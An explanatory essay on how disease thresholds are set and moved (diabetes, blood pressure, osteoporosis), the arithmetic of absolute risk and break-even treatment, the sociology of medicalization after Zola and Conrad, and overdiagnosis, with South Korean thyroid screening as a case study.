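# Medicalization, overdiagnosis and the drift of disease categories

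## Where the line between healthy and ill is drawn

Unlike pneumonia, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and osteoporosis (thin, easily broken bones) cause no symptoms in most people who have them, who learn of the condition from a measurement. A doctor compares the measurement with a threshold, and anyone at or beyond that value has the condition. Over the past half century, expert committees have moved many thresholds closer to the average and named new categories for people who fall just short of them. As a result, millions of people who would once have been considered healthy now receive a diagnosis. Physicians and sociologists have long disagreed about how much good this has done. Judging that requires knowing how thresholds are set and what happens to the people near them when they are moved.

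### Measurements without a natural break

People's blood pressure, blood sugar and bone density vary continuously from low to high. A blood pressure reading gives the systolic pressure just after the heart contracts and the lower diastolic pressure between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Laboratories report fasting blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A T-score expresses bone density on a scale where zero is the average for a young white woman and negative numbers mean thinner bones.

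Risk also usually rises along the scale, with no jump to show where to draw the line. *Changing The Rules*, an excerpt from a book by Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, uses bone density as an example. The World Health Organization (WHO) first defined osteoporosis as a T-score below −2.5. Women below that line break more bones than women above it, but the same is true of a line at −1 or at zero.

The search for a threshold has been more thorough for blood sugar. WHO's *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006), based on a 2005 expert review, concluded that studies of deaths and heart disease had shown no definite threshold. Retinopathy, the damage to the retina that diabetes causes, comes closest to supplying one. When researchers sort people by blood sugar into ten equal groups, from lowest to highest, retinopathy becomes markedly more common around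 the ninth. The exact threshold depends on choices such as whether to use the bottom or the middle of that group and whether to include people already on treatment. Three data sets gave fasting values of 5.9 to 6.1 mmol/L with treated patients included and 6.0 to 6.4 without them, while a study that followed people for 11 years found the rise at 7.0.

In a few populations, including the Pima Indians of the United States, the distribution of blood glucose has two overlapping humps instead of one. The point where the humps cross, which seems a natural place to draw the line, ranged from 5.7 to 8.5 mmol/L across 26 countries, and WHO's experts noted that it need not mark any change in health.

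One candidate cutoff for blood pressure is about 127 mmHg systolic, above which the risk of stiff arteries appeared to climb faster in *Interaction of hypertension and remnant cholesterol on arterial stiffness*, a 2026 study of middle-aged and elderly Chinese people. The researchers warned against treating that point as a biological or clinical threshold.

Doctors still divide the scale because they have to make a yes-or-no decision about treatment, and health officials want to count the ill. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* gives both reasons and describes the resulting loss of information. With a threshold of 140, a reading of 141 gets the same label as 190 but a different one from 139.

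### Who chooses

There is no natural line between healthy and ill, so a guideline panel draws one. A guideline panel is a committee of experts, usually convened by a professional society or public body, that sets diagnostic criteria or advises on treatment. The American Diabetes Association set up a typical one, the Expert Committee on the Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus, in May 1995 to review the research published since 1979 and decide whether the definition of diabetes should change. The members met several times, sent a draft to the international diabetes community and revised it in response to the replies. WHO's group met for three days in Geneva, with instructions to consider cost-effectiveness and feasibility as well as the science, and to think of whole populations before individuals.

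Those instructions are reasonable value judgments. Welch and colleagues think that panels also bring less visible values, because specialists care most about the disease they treat and so worry more about missing a person who might benefit than about treating one who won't. The three critics offer no measurements to support this impression, but it gives a reason to expect panels to err toward treating too many people.

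### Why a small move adds many people

In a hypothetical population, systolic pressure follows a bell curve with a mean of 125 mmHg and a standard deviation of 15. A diagnostic threshold of 140 is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of people lie above it. A threshold of 130 is only a third of a standard deviation above the mean, and about 37% lie above it. Lowering the threshold from 140 to 130 therefore raises the number of patients per 1,000 adults from 159 to 369.

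Lowering the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 makes 210 more people per 1,000 eligible for the diagnosis. Lowering it from 160 to 150 would add only about 38, because fewer people have pressures at the high end of the distribution than near the middle. Everyone added by the move from 140 to 130 also has lower pressure than anyone who qualified before.

A pre-disease is a named category for people below the threshold of a disease but above what is called normal. It extends even further into the thick part of the distribution. If a panel created one for readings between 120 and 130, the category would include another 26% of this population and leave 37% as normal.

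Much of the argument began in 1997, when the Expert Committee lowered the fasting blood sugar threshold for diabetes from 140 mg/dL to 126 (7.0 mmol/L). Woolf and Rothemich (1998), in *New Diabetes Guidelines*, objected that the change moved the definition into "the central bulge of the bell curve", where most Americans' blood sugar falls. Among Americans aged 40 to 74 without a diagnosis, 2.2 million had levels above 140 and another 1.9 million had levels between 126 and 140, so the change nearly doubled the number of undiagnosed people above the threshold.

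"Central bulge" is a little strong. By the two physicians' own figures, about 4 million undiagnosed people were above the new threshold of 126, and the committee's advice to screen everyone from age 45 covered some 80 million. The age ranges don't match exactly, but 126 was clearly still in the upper tail of the distribution. The numbers do support the claim that the number of people at each level rises quickly as the threshold moves toward the middle.

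### The case for 126

Skyler (1998), in *Simplifying the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus*, defended the change in the same issue. He argued that the old line of 140 mg/dL was too high because the risk of retinopathy begins below it. It also did not match the oral glucose tolerance test, which diagnoses diabetes if blood sugar is at least 200 mg/dL two hours after the patient drinks a sugar solution. Few doctors used that inconvenient test, and the fasting test they relied on missed people at the 140 line whom the other would have caught. In Skyler's view, the new line did not increase the number of people with diabetes, only the number who knew they had it.

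Whether he was right depends on how diabetes is defined. If it means failing the glucose tolerance test, then a patient with a fasting value of 130 mg/dL who would have failed the test already had diabetes. But Woolf and Rothemich estimated that at least 1 million of the 1.9 million people added by the committee would previously have been told that their glucose tolerance was normal or only impaired, so for them the diagnosis was new. The tolerance test's cutoff of 200 mg/dL is also a choice, because the studies that WHO reviewed put the rise in retinopathy anywhere from 8.5 to 13.3 mmol/L (about 153 to 239 mg/dL) after the glucose drink.

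More fundamentally, Woolf and Rothemich objected that the committee had treated a risk factor as a disease. A risk factor is a trait that raises the chance of a later illness but is not itself felt as one. Each year, only 1 to 5% of people with impaired glucose tolerance developed manifestations of diabetes, and after ten years most did not have the disease. They wrote that calling a fasting glucose level of 130 diabetes was like calling high cholesterol heart disease. They also pointed out that no trial had shown a health benefit from lowering glucose in the 126 to 140 range.

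WHO's experts kept the diabetes threshold at a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL when they met in 2005, because it identifies a group with significantly more early deaths and complications. This is good evidence that people above the threshold are at higher risk, but showing that they benefit from being diagnosed requires a different kind of data.

### Absolute risk and the number needed to treat

Absolute risk is the chance that a person has an event within a stated period, such as 5 in 100 over ten years. Relative risk is one such chance divided by another. *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment* (Glasziou and Irwig, 1995) gives an example in which 12% of untreated patients and 9% of treated patients die. The relative risk is 9/12, or 75%, so treatment cuts the risk by a quarter. The absolute reduction is 3 percentage points.

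Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 12% to 9%, a reduction of a quarter. If the same treatment goes to people whose risk is only 2%, it is reasonable to assume that it also removes a quarter of their risk, leaving 1.5%. An advertisement could truthfully claim a 25% reduction for both groups, though the second group's risk falls by only half a percentage point, compared with 3 points for the first.

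The number needed to treat is how many people must receive treatment for a stated period for one of them to avoid the event. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, calculate it as 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. This gives 1/0.03, or about 33 patients for each death avoided, in the first group and 200 in the second.

Woolf and Rothemich applied similar arithmetic to diabetes. In a landmark trial, intensive treatment of type 1 diabetes reduced albuminuria, a leak of protein into the urine that signals kidney damage, by 44%. They calculated that, because kidney failure is so rare, preventing one case would take 1,695 patient-years of such treatment, which implies a starting risk of about 1.3 cases per 1,000 patients a year. They cite a rate of 8.4 per 1,000 among Native Americans with fasting sugar below 140, a high-risk population. If the same 44% reduction applied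 there, preventing one case would take about 270 patient-years.

### The break-even rule

Treatment also does harm. People at high risk have more to gain from a drug, but its side effects tend to affect high-risk and low-risk patients at similar rates. Glasziou and Irwig express this as an equation in which net benefit equals risk times the relative risk reduction, minus harm.

Write r for a person's risk without treatment, b for the share of that risk that treatment removes, and h for the chance that treatment causes a harm as bad as the event it prevents, all over the same period. Treatment lowers the risk from r to r(1 − b), so the person gains rb and pays h. The bargain is worth taking when

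rb > h, which is the same as r > h/b.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive the same ratio from decision theory in *The threshold model revisited*. If a drug removes a quarter of the risk (b = 0.25) and seriously harms 2 people in 100 (h = 0.02), the break-even risk is 0.02/0.25, or 8%.

| Risk without treatment | Events avoided per 100 treated | Harms per 100 treated | Number needed to treat | Net result per 100 |
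|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 20 | 3 better off |
| 8% | 2 | 2 | 50 | even |
| 4% | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1 worse off |

The drug has the same relative effect in every row of the table. Lowering a threshold adds people from nearer the bottom of the table than those already under treatment.

Glasziou and Irwig tested the rule on warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to strokes, and warfarin cut that risk by about 73% across five trials. It can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain. They compared the benefit and harm using ratings of quality of life after a stroke, which made one death about as bad as four strokes. On this scale, benefit and harm balanced at a stroke risk of 2 to 3% a year. About 42% of the patients in one of the trials had none of the three clinical features that raise the risk, and for them benefit and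 harm were roughly equal. About 26% also had normal heart scans, and those patients did not gain, although the trial as a whole was a clear success. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) warn in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* that a good average can hide many low-risk people who did not benefit.

### Where the rule runs out

The equation holds only if b is the same at every level of risk, and sometimes it isn't. Glasziou and Irwig cite an analysis of 13 trials of drugs given to steady the heart rhythm after a heart attack. Patients with a yearly risk of death above 15% benefited, but patients at low risk died more often on the drugs than off them, presumably because the drugs can also disturb the rhythm.

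The equation also needs a value for h, which panels often fail to provide. Moynihan and colleagues describe a study in which few of the panels that had changed disease definitions reported on the possible harms of diagnosing more people. Leaving h out in effect sets it to zero, and then any r above zero justifies treatment.

However, counting absolute benefit can increase the number of patients. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a 2025 modelling study, compared two ways of choosing who in China should take cholesterol-lowering statins. Treating people at high risk would cover 15.5% of the population studied. Treating everyone who could expect at least as much benefit as the least-helped member of the high-risk group would cover 29.7%, and the number needed to treat for the lowest-risk additions was 35, against 22 for the best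 candidates. The wider treatment may well be worthwhile. But the study based its minimum on the smallest benefit in the high-risk group rather than on an estimate of harm, so it isn't a break-even point in the sense above.

The phrase "as bad as" is harder to apply because benefits and harms differ in kind. A diabetes diagnosis might spare someone kidney failure in twenty years, but Woolf and Rothemich list its immediate burdens: worry, trouble with jobs and insurance, blood tests, eye and foot examinations, and perhaps a drug that lowers blood sugar too far. Laboratory tests cannot determine how many years of such appointments are as bad as kidney failure.

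Djulbegovic and colleagues deal with this by multiplying h by a weight that expresses how much the patient minds the harm compared with the disease. In the example above, the break-even point falls from 8% to 4% for someone who thinks the harm half as bad as the event, and rises to 16% for someone who thinks it twice as bad. Patients do seem to vary this much. In *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, a clinician estimated that 80% of patients would want an absolute reduction of at least 10 percentage points before taking dutasteride, a prostate drug, and that the other 20% might settle for 5. That is one doctor's guess, but people who write a guideline with a single threshold have to make a similar assumption, even if they don't state it.

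*Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes Quanstrum and Hayward's proposal to set two thresholds for treatment. Above the upper one, doctors would recommend treatment whatever the patient's preferences, and below the lower one they would advise against it. Between the two, the patient would weigh the options and decide. This works for treatment, which a patient can decline, but diagnosis has no such middle range. A person whose fasting sugar is 126 mg/dL on repeated tests has diabetes whether or not the label seems worth having.

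## Medicalization

Diabetes was already considered a medical problem when the Expert Committee lowered its diagnostic threshold in 1997, but childbirth, drunkenness and old age were once handled mostly by families, priests and the police. In the 1970s, sociologists began to ask how these had become the responsibility of doctors. They used the term medicalization for the process by which people come to define and treat a human condition as a medical problem. Most writers who use the term think the process has gone too far, but the definition is neutral.

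### Zola's argument

The American sociologist Irving Zola argued in *Medicine as an Institution of Social Control* (1972) that medicine was pushing aside religion and law as the authority on how people should live. In his account, the clergy of medieval Europe interpreted every part of communal life. Legal ideas such as rights and contracts took over during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the law's prestige peaked between 1815 and 1914. Two world wars damaged that prestige, and doctors took over the role of giving final judgments, which they made in the name of health. Zola told his audience in Leiden that he could not prove much of this sweeping history in the traditional sense.

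His account of how medicine's reach grows in ordinary practice was more convincing. A patient's medical history once covered past diseases, operations and the causes of relatives' deaths. By 1972 a doctor might also ask about living arrangements, work and sexual satisfaction. Doctors kept sole control of surgery and prescription drugs, which had uses far beyond treating disease, such as reshaping a nose or calming someone's nerves. They also had near-exclusive access to the inside of the body, so anything that affected the body's interior could become their concern. And people arguing for almost any cause had learned to cite medical evidence.

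Zola thought that a problem came under medical control if a recognised disease agent caused it, if it led to a medical condition, or if a medical intervention could prevent or treat it. Almost any problem meets at least one of these criteria. Poverty meets the second because it leads to illness, and justified distress meets the third because a sedative can change a person's mood.

He denied that doctors' ambition explained the change. He argued that a complex technological society comes to rely on experts, often reluctantly, and that medicine's role was partly "thrust upon it". He cited a British study by Dunnell and Cartwright in which the share of people willing to take a personal problem to a doctor rose from 25% to 41% within five years.

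### Conrad's levels

Twenty years later, the sociologist Peter Conrad reviewed the research that had followed and tightened the definition in *Medicalization and Social Control* (1992). For Conrad, people medicalize a problem when they describe it in medical language or use a medical framework to understand it, even if no doctor ever sees it.

Medicalization can happen at three levels. At the conceptual level, people adopt a medical vocabulary for the problem, as Alcoholics Anonymous did in treating alcoholism as a disease with little help from physicians. At the institutional level, an organisation adopts a medical approach, and doctors may only certify who qualifies for benefits while other staff do the daily work. At the interactional level, a doctor diagnoses or treats an individual patient, for example by prescribing tranquillisers for an unhappy family life.

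A condition can be medicalized at one level but not another. Researchers generally agreed that menopause had become a medical concept, but a Canadian survey found that relatively few women took hormones for it. Conrad therefore treats medicalization as a matter of degree. He regards childbirth as almost fully medicalized and opiate addiction as partly so. Spouse abuse is barely medicalized, because the feminist movement had already defined the problem and built shelters, and some emergency department staff resisted taking it on.

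A disease category can also widen after medicine has adopted it. Category drift is change over time in who falls under a disease name, and it doesn't require a numerical threshold. Alzheimer's disease was once an obscure disorder, distinct from senile dementia. Once age was no longer a criterion, the category expanded to include older patients with dementia, and Alzheimer's became one of the top five causes of death in the United States.

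Early researchers looked for evidence that doctors had driven such changes, and sometimes found it. Pawluch argued that vaccines and better living standards had left American pediatricians with fewer sick children, so they took up troublesome behaviour to maintain their practices. Halpern replied that academic specialists, bored by routine care, had led this shift. By 2005 Conrad thought that the main drivers had changed from doctors to biotechnology (especially drug companies), consumers, and managed care, the American system in which insurers control which treatments they pay for. Doctors still decided who got treatment, but they played a smaller part in creating the categories.

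Conrad supported this claim with case examples. Cases can show that a company or a patients' group led a particular change, but not what share of all changes each led. He had noted in 1992 that researchers knew rather little about the extent of medicalization and needed to measure it.

### Neighbouring ideas

Overdiagnosis happens to individual patients who receive a correct diagnosis that does them no good. For example, a man may be diagnosed with a prostate cancer that would never have troubled him before he died of something else. This is not medicalization, because cancer was already a medical problem. Childbirth in a hospital is medicalized even though it requires no diagnosis of disease.

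Medicalization also differs from overtreating a real disease. A doctor who prescribes three weeks of antibiotics for pneumonia when one would do has misjudged the length of treatment, but everyone agrees that pneumonia is a medical problem.

Health can also become a moral question. Heart disease has long been a medical condition, but campaigns for exercise and low-cholesterol diets have made it partly a matter of conduct, for which other people may blame the patient. Conrad calls this "healthicization" and distinguishes it from medicalization, which turns moral questions into medical ones. He therefore doesn't count advice to exercise for one's heart as medicalizing exercise.

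Lower diagnostic thresholds fit this scheme awkwardly. High blood pressure was a medical condition long before panels lowered its threshold, so the change widens an existing category. But for a person whose reading now qualifies for a diagnosis, something that was not a problem has become a medical one. On the broad definition this is also medicalization, even though medicine has not taken authority from religion or the law.

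### Hard cases

Zola reported that around 1900 virtually all American births took place outside hospitals and without medical supervision. By 1972 well over 90% took place in hospitals. This happened without anyone having to call pregnancy a disease, so medicalization doesn't require a diagnosis. Later reforms brought birthing rooms, nurse-midwives and "natural childbirth", but Conrad denies that they demedicalized birth, because demedicalization occurs only when people stop defining a problem in medical terms and no longer think medical treatment appropriate. Replacing a doctor with a midwife who works within a medical framework doesn't meet that definition. Birth also became much safer over the same decades, partly thanks to antibiotics and blood transfusion, and the term "medicalization" includes both that gain and the loss of control that many women resented.

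A small change in wording can move the boundary between grief and depression. Until 2013, clinicians using the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, were not supposed to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the symptoms were unusually severe, for example if the mourner was suicidal. The fifth edition, DSM-5, dropped this bereavement exclusion. A mourner who has had enough of the listed symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite, for two weeks can now receive the diagnosis.

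Supporters of removing the DSM's bereavement exclusion for depression pointed out that the manual made no such exception for divorce or the loss of a job, and that the exclusion could keep treatment from someone who was both bereaved and depressed. Critics replied that ordinary mourning often looks like depression after two weeks. Both arguments can be right about different mourners. The change did not make grief itself a disorder, and clinicians using the manual are still expected to distinguish grief from depression. The 2022 revision added prolonged grief disorder, for adults whose intense grief persists for at least a year. This is a clearer case of medicalization because clinicians now diagnose the grief itself.

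Supporters of a medical view of addiction hope it will replace blame. Zola expected that declaring alcoholism a disease would cut arrests by 10 to 50% in many American jurisdictions and send drinkers to medical facilities instead. But a medical view rarely replaces blame completely. Conrad describes addiction as a medical-legal hybrid because criminal courts still deal with drug users whom doctors regard as ill.

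Zola also doubted that an illness label removes blame even in ordinary cases. He asked forty undergraduates how they had explained, or would explain, a recent illness or injury to a child under five. In their accounts, the child always asked what the sick person had done wrong, and no student corrected the child. Adults simplify for small children, so this is weak evidence of what the students believed. But adults asked in surveys "why did you get it?" also often bring up personal responsibility, and Zola thought the two findings supported the same conclusion.

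Some sufferers campaign for a medical label. A small group of Vietnam veterans worked with psychiatrists to create the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder and get it into the DSM's third edition. Advocates of "sexual addiction" attracted much publicity but never won official recognition. People with chronic fatigue syndrome have sought recognition from doctors who doubted them, since a diagnosis can bring insurance cover, disability benefits and the relief of being believed. Doctors are the reluctant party in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that medicalization is imposed by the medical profession.

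Medicalization can be reversed, as the case of homosexuality shows. In the nineteenth century some people welcomed a medical account of homosexuality because it seemed wrong to punish people for a hereditary condition they had not chosen. By the 1970s the gay liberation movement saw the diagnosis as harmful in itself. After protests, and with support from some psychiatrists, the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. A narrower diagnosis, for people distressed by their orientation, remained in the association's diagnostic manual until 1987. Conrad calls the vote "at least a symbolic demedicalization" and adds that the AIDS epidemic partly brought the medical view back.

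According to Conrad, medicalization has far outpaced demedicalization, which usually requires an organised movement. Gay men and lesbians had a shared identity and a strong reason to fight the diagnosis of homosexuality. People with a fasting blood sugar of 127 mg/dL have neither, so they are less likely to organise against a diagnostic threshold that panels have set too low.

### The case against medicalization

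Critics argue that medicalization is bad because it turns social problems into individual ones, gives experts power over ordinary life and teaches people to see themselves as ill. The bioethicist Erik Parens (2011), in *On good and bad forms of medicalization*, examined this criticism of drugs and other technologies that people use to change themselves, and found that it can both clarify and obscure. The sociologist Nikolas Rose (2007), in *Beyond medicalisation*, doubted that the concept offers an explanation or grounds for condemnation.

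Conrad gives examples of social problems that become individual ones when they are medicalized. If a battered woman's trouble is called a syndrome, the response is therapy, and attention moves away from the inequality that exposed her to violence. Policymakers may prefer this because medical solutions look more manageable than economic or political ones. But the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder had the opposite effect. Psychiatrists had looked for the cause in the soldier's own background, and the new diagnosis attributed it to war. Rose adds that doctors have worked on whole populations since at least the early nineteenth century, when they mapped disease across cities and helped design sewers. A medical description can therefore hide a social cause or reveal it, which fits Parens's view that medicalization has good and bad forms.

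There is some evidence for the worry about medical power. Conrad cites Pastor's 1978 comparison of how police and medical rescue units dealt with public drunkenness, in which 77% of the rescue units' contacts ended in official processing, compared with 14% of the police's. The rescue units may have met people in worse condition, but the result counts against the assumption that medicine is always the gentler authority. Rose answers that doctors do not force labels on unwilling adults, apart from prisoners and people in compulsory psychiatric care, and that law, bioethics and patients' own demands now limit what doctors can do. This is true of consultations but less true of benefits. Conrad describes how only a physician can certify that an elderly person needs care under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. In such cases, a family can refuse the medical description only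 by giving up the help.

Rose largely accepts that medicine teaches people how to see themselves. He thinks it has helped shape modern people, even their table manners, and that this alone is no reason to criticize it. He also denies that people are passive. In his account, marketers of antidepressants study what people already hope for and attach the drug to those hopes, and people use the resulting ideas in their own ways. But someone who willingly adopts a label can still be worse off for it, and Rose's essay offers no data on whether people are.

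Enthusiasts for self-shaping technologies accuse their critics of "pharmacological Calvinism", the suspicion that relief from a pill is morally worse than relief a person has earned. Parens thinks this countercharge, too, both illuminates and obscures. Being a drug is not in itself an argument against an antidepressant, but a critic has a serious argument if they can show that the patient would have recovered as well without it and now believes she has a lifelong illness.

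Even if all the critics' premises were true, they would still need to compare medicalization with the alternatives to support their conclusion. Conrad concedes that sociologists have offered few workable alternatives to the medical approach to problems such as alcoholism. In 1972, the alternative for someone found drunk on the street was often jail.

### A change of jurisdiction

Rose complains that a single word covers public health campaigns against childhood obesity, contraceptive pills that only a doctor may prescribe, and drugs for everyday unhappiness. He accepts that "medicalisation" might serve as a neutral name for issues that have become part of medicine, and as the start of an analysis. Conrad similarly holds that the concept does not imply that medicine has taken on too much. Busfield (2017), in *The Concept of Medicalisation Reassessed*, notes that the term has somewhat fallen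 out of fashion among sociologists, partly because it seems too critical of medicine, though this objection largely does not apply when the term is used neutrally.

Showing how veterans and psychiatrists created a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is false. Doctors can also gain authority over a problem without being able to help. Zola quotes the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who wrote that the medical profession has first claim over whatever is labelled an illness, "irrespective of its capacity to deal with it effectively".

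A sociologist could trace who proposed the 1997 threshold for diabetes, who objected and which institutions adopted it. That history would not show whether the change saved thousands of people from blindness or none. Finding out would require counting the complications that newly diagnosed people avoided and the burdens the diagnosis placed on them.

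## Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is a diagnosis that is correct by current criteria but either identifies something that would never have harmed the person or gives them a label that does them more harm than good. Unlike medicalization, which can be good or bad, overdiagnosis is bad by definition. A claim of overdiagnosis is a claim about what would have happened without the diagnosis. Researchers can't observe that, so they have to estimate it, and much of the argument is about how to do so.

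### Errors that look similar

People often confuse overdiagnosis with diagnostic errors and with other kinds of unnecessary medicine, as Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues note in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025). In breast screening, a mammogram may show a suspicious shadow that a biopsy reveals to be healthy tissue, which is a false positive. A doctor may recognise a real problem but attribute it to the wrong condition, which is a misdiagnosis. In overdiagnosis, the biopsy correctly identifies a cancer, but the cancer would never have troubled the woman.

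Hofmann (2017) stresses in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis* that an overdiagnosed result is a true positive. A second opinion will therefore confirm it. Better tests don't solve the problem, and a more sensitive test can make it worse by finding smaller abnormalities.

Overtreatment, meaning treatment that a patient does not need, usually follows overdiagnosis because doctors cannot tell at the time which early cancers are harmless. But overdiagnosis can also occur without overtreatment. If doctors only monitor a man's harmless prostate cancer, he avoids surgery but still has the diagnosis. According to Piessens and colleagues, this can lead to anxiety, repeated tests, difficulty getting insurance and, often, eventual treatment.

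### Overdetection and overdefinition

Overdetection means finding a real abnormality that would never have caused harm. It happens through screening (testing people without symptoms) and by accident, when a scan for one problem reveals another. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) gives the examples of small thyroid cancers found on ultrasound and benign adrenal growths found on CT scans.

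Overdefinition means widening the criteria for a disease until they include people at low risk. Someone can then become a patient without any change in their body or test results. Bulliard and Chiolero call it a more subtle form of overdiagnosis and cite the lowering of blood pressure thresholds as an example.

Doctors can reduce overdetection by testing fewer healthy people, but a guideline panel has to change the criteria to reduce overdefinition. The 1997 diabetes committee risked both overdetection and overdefinition because it lowered the diagnostic threshold and advised screening everyone from age 45.

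### The lesion or the lifetime

According to Bulliard and Chiolero, overdiagnosis used to mean diagnosing an inconsequential disease, or "pseudodisease", regardless of who the patient was or how doctors had found it. This definition concerned only the lesion, or abnormal tissue. As screening spread, epidemiologists came to use a definition that also depends on the patient, in which overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a condition that would have caused no symptoms in that person's lifetime if it had gone undetected.

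In the epidemiological sense, a diagnosis is overdiagnosis when the person dies of something else before the abnormality would have caused symptoms. A tumour that never grows would never cause symptoms, so diagnosing it is overdiagnosis whatever the person's age.

Whether detecting a slow-growing tumour is overdiagnosis depends on whether the patient would die of something else before it caused symptoms. Suppose a tumour would cause symptoms in 12 years, and that 10% of 50-year-olds and 70% of 80-year-olds die of other causes within that time (these figures are illustrative). If screening finds this tumour in 100 people of each age, 10 of the 50-year-olds and 70 of the 80-year-olds are overdiagnosed. A pathologist who examined only the tumours would see no difference between the two groups and would not identify any of them as pseudodisease.

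A scan that found the same tumour 20 years before symptoms would overdiagnose more people at both ages, because more of them would die of something else before symptoms appeared. Earlier detection therefore increases overdiagnosis, though it is usually presented as pure gain.

### Why nobody can point to a case

A doctor who finds an early cancer normally treats it. If the patient is well ten years later, her good health doesn't show whether the treatment cured a dangerous cancer or removed a harmless one. Hofmann describes how doctor and patient will happily believe that the treatment saved a life, which epidemiologists call the "popularity paradox". A screening programme that overdiagnoses many people will therefore have many grateful survivors.

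Overdiagnosis can be confirmed in an individual only if the person goes untreated, never develops symptoms and dies of another cause. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate how often it occurs by studying whole populations.

### Estimating the excess

The usual way to estimate overdiagnosis is to compare the number of diagnoses with the number expected without the new testing. Suppose doctors in a region diagnose 100 cases of a cancer each year, then start screening and diagnose 160. If the disease has become more common, deaths should eventually rise too, unless treatment improves. If screening is only finding cancers sooner, diagnoses among people too old for screening should later fall below the expected number, because doctors will already have found some of their cancers. If neither happens and the excess persists, overdiagnosis is the most likely explanation.

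If screening catches dangerous cancers in time, deaths should fall. A large rise in diagnoses with no matching fall in deaths suggests that most of the extra patients had little to gain from being diagnosed.

Some programmes save lives but also overdiagnose people. Carter's *Overdiagnosis* (2017) gives a cautious estimate of three overdiagnosed women for each life saved by breast screening. Bulliard and Chiolero observe that some people think this trade-off is well worth it and others don't. The ratio is also uncertain. Piessens and colleagues warn that such estimates need long follow-up and good registers, and depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

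### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea introduced a free national screening programme in 1999, and ultrasound scans of healthy people's thyroids became widespread. Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while the death rate stayed roughly the same, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2026). Most of the increase was in papillary cancer, a type with a very good prognosis.

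If the 1993 rate is the right baseline, 14 of every 15 diagnoses in 2011, or 93%, were excess. This is an upper estimate, because doctors in 1993 probably missed some cancers that mattered, and some of the 2011 cancers would have been diagnosed later.

Autopsies find nodules in the thyroids of up to 50 to 60% of adults, and Druszcz and colleagues estimate that 5 to 13% of nodules found incidentally on scans are cancerous. Multiplying these figures suggests that 2.5 to 8% of adults have a thyroid cancer that a thorough enough search could find. The estimate is rough because autopsies pick up smaller nodules than scans do, but it is far higher than the death rate from thyroid cancer, which is below 1 in 100,000 a year in most countries.

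No randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works. In 2015, a Korean guideline committee advised against ultrasound screening of healthy people. By then, many patients had already been treated for cancers that would never have troubled them, and anyone whose whole thyroid is removed needs hormone tablets for life.

### How much of the rise is real

Druszcz and colleagues accept that overdiagnosis is the main reason for the worldwide rise in thyroid cancer, but doubt it is the only one. Overdiagnosis alone should mainly increase diagnoses of small tumours, but diagnoses of papillary cancers larger than 4 cm have also risen. In Queensland, Australia, the rate of advanced thyroid cancer more than doubled between 1982–86 and 2002–08. In the United States, mortality from advanced papillary cancer rose by 2.9% a year from 1994 to 2013.

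The American death figures are the hardest to attribute to better scans. Scans can move a tumour into a more advanced stage by revealing spread that doctors would once have missed, but they don't cause deaths. Thyroid cancer also kills so few people that a modest real increase in dangerous cases could easily go unnoticed in the overall death rate, especially if treatment was improving. Stable mortality is therefore weaker evidence of overdiagnosis for thyroid cancer than it would be for lung cancer.

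Suggested causes include obesity, pollution, radiation and hormone-disrupting chemicals. The evidence is best for obesity, but the effect is small. In a cohort of 255,051 adults, the risk of thyroid cancer was 1.47 times as high in obese people without metabolic disorders as in people of normal weight, and 1.26 times as high in obese people with them. Even if an entire population went from normal weight to obese, the larger of these increases in risk would raise diagnoses by only 47%, whereas diagnoses in South Korea rose by about 1,400%. Obese people also see doctors more often, according to the review, so part of the association may come from extra scans.

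The review attributes about 50% of the increase in papillary thyroid cancer to overdiagnosis. It also cites estimates that 34 to 93% of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2008–2012 were overdiagnosed, depending on the country. The first figure is a share of the increase, and the second is a share of all diagnoses. If diagnoses triple from 100 to 300 and half of the increase is overdiagnosis, then 100 of the 300 diagnoses, or a third, are overdiagnosed. The review is a narrative one and gives no pooled estimate of its own. Its case for a second cause of the increase is reasonable for countries where diagnoses rose slowly, but it changes little about the explanation for South Korea.

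### When the diagnosis is a risk factor

Bulliard and Chiolero count high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoporosis among the conditions that doctors can overdiagnose. A given tumour either would or would not have caused symptoms, but high blood pressure is a risk factor, and most people who have it will never have the stroke or heart attack that treatment aims to prevent. If overdiagnosis means diagnosing someone whom the condition would never have harmed, then most people with high blood pressure are overdiagnosed, even in groups that clearly benefit from treatment.

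The hypothetical drug from the first section, which removes a quarter of the risk and seriously harms 2 people in 100, shows the difficulty.

| Of 100 people treated | Risk of 20% | Risk of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Would never have had the event | 80 | 96 |
| Have the event anyway | 15 | 3 |
| Avoid the event through treatment | 5 | 1 |
| Suffer a serious harm | 2 | 2 |

In both groups, the great majority "would never have had the event". By the break-even rule, the drug is still worth taking at a risk of 20% but not at 4%. Calling 80% of the higher-risk group overdiagnosed would be like telling people whose houses never burned down that they had wasted their money on insurance. The drug lowered their risk, and whether taking it was sensible depends on its burdens.

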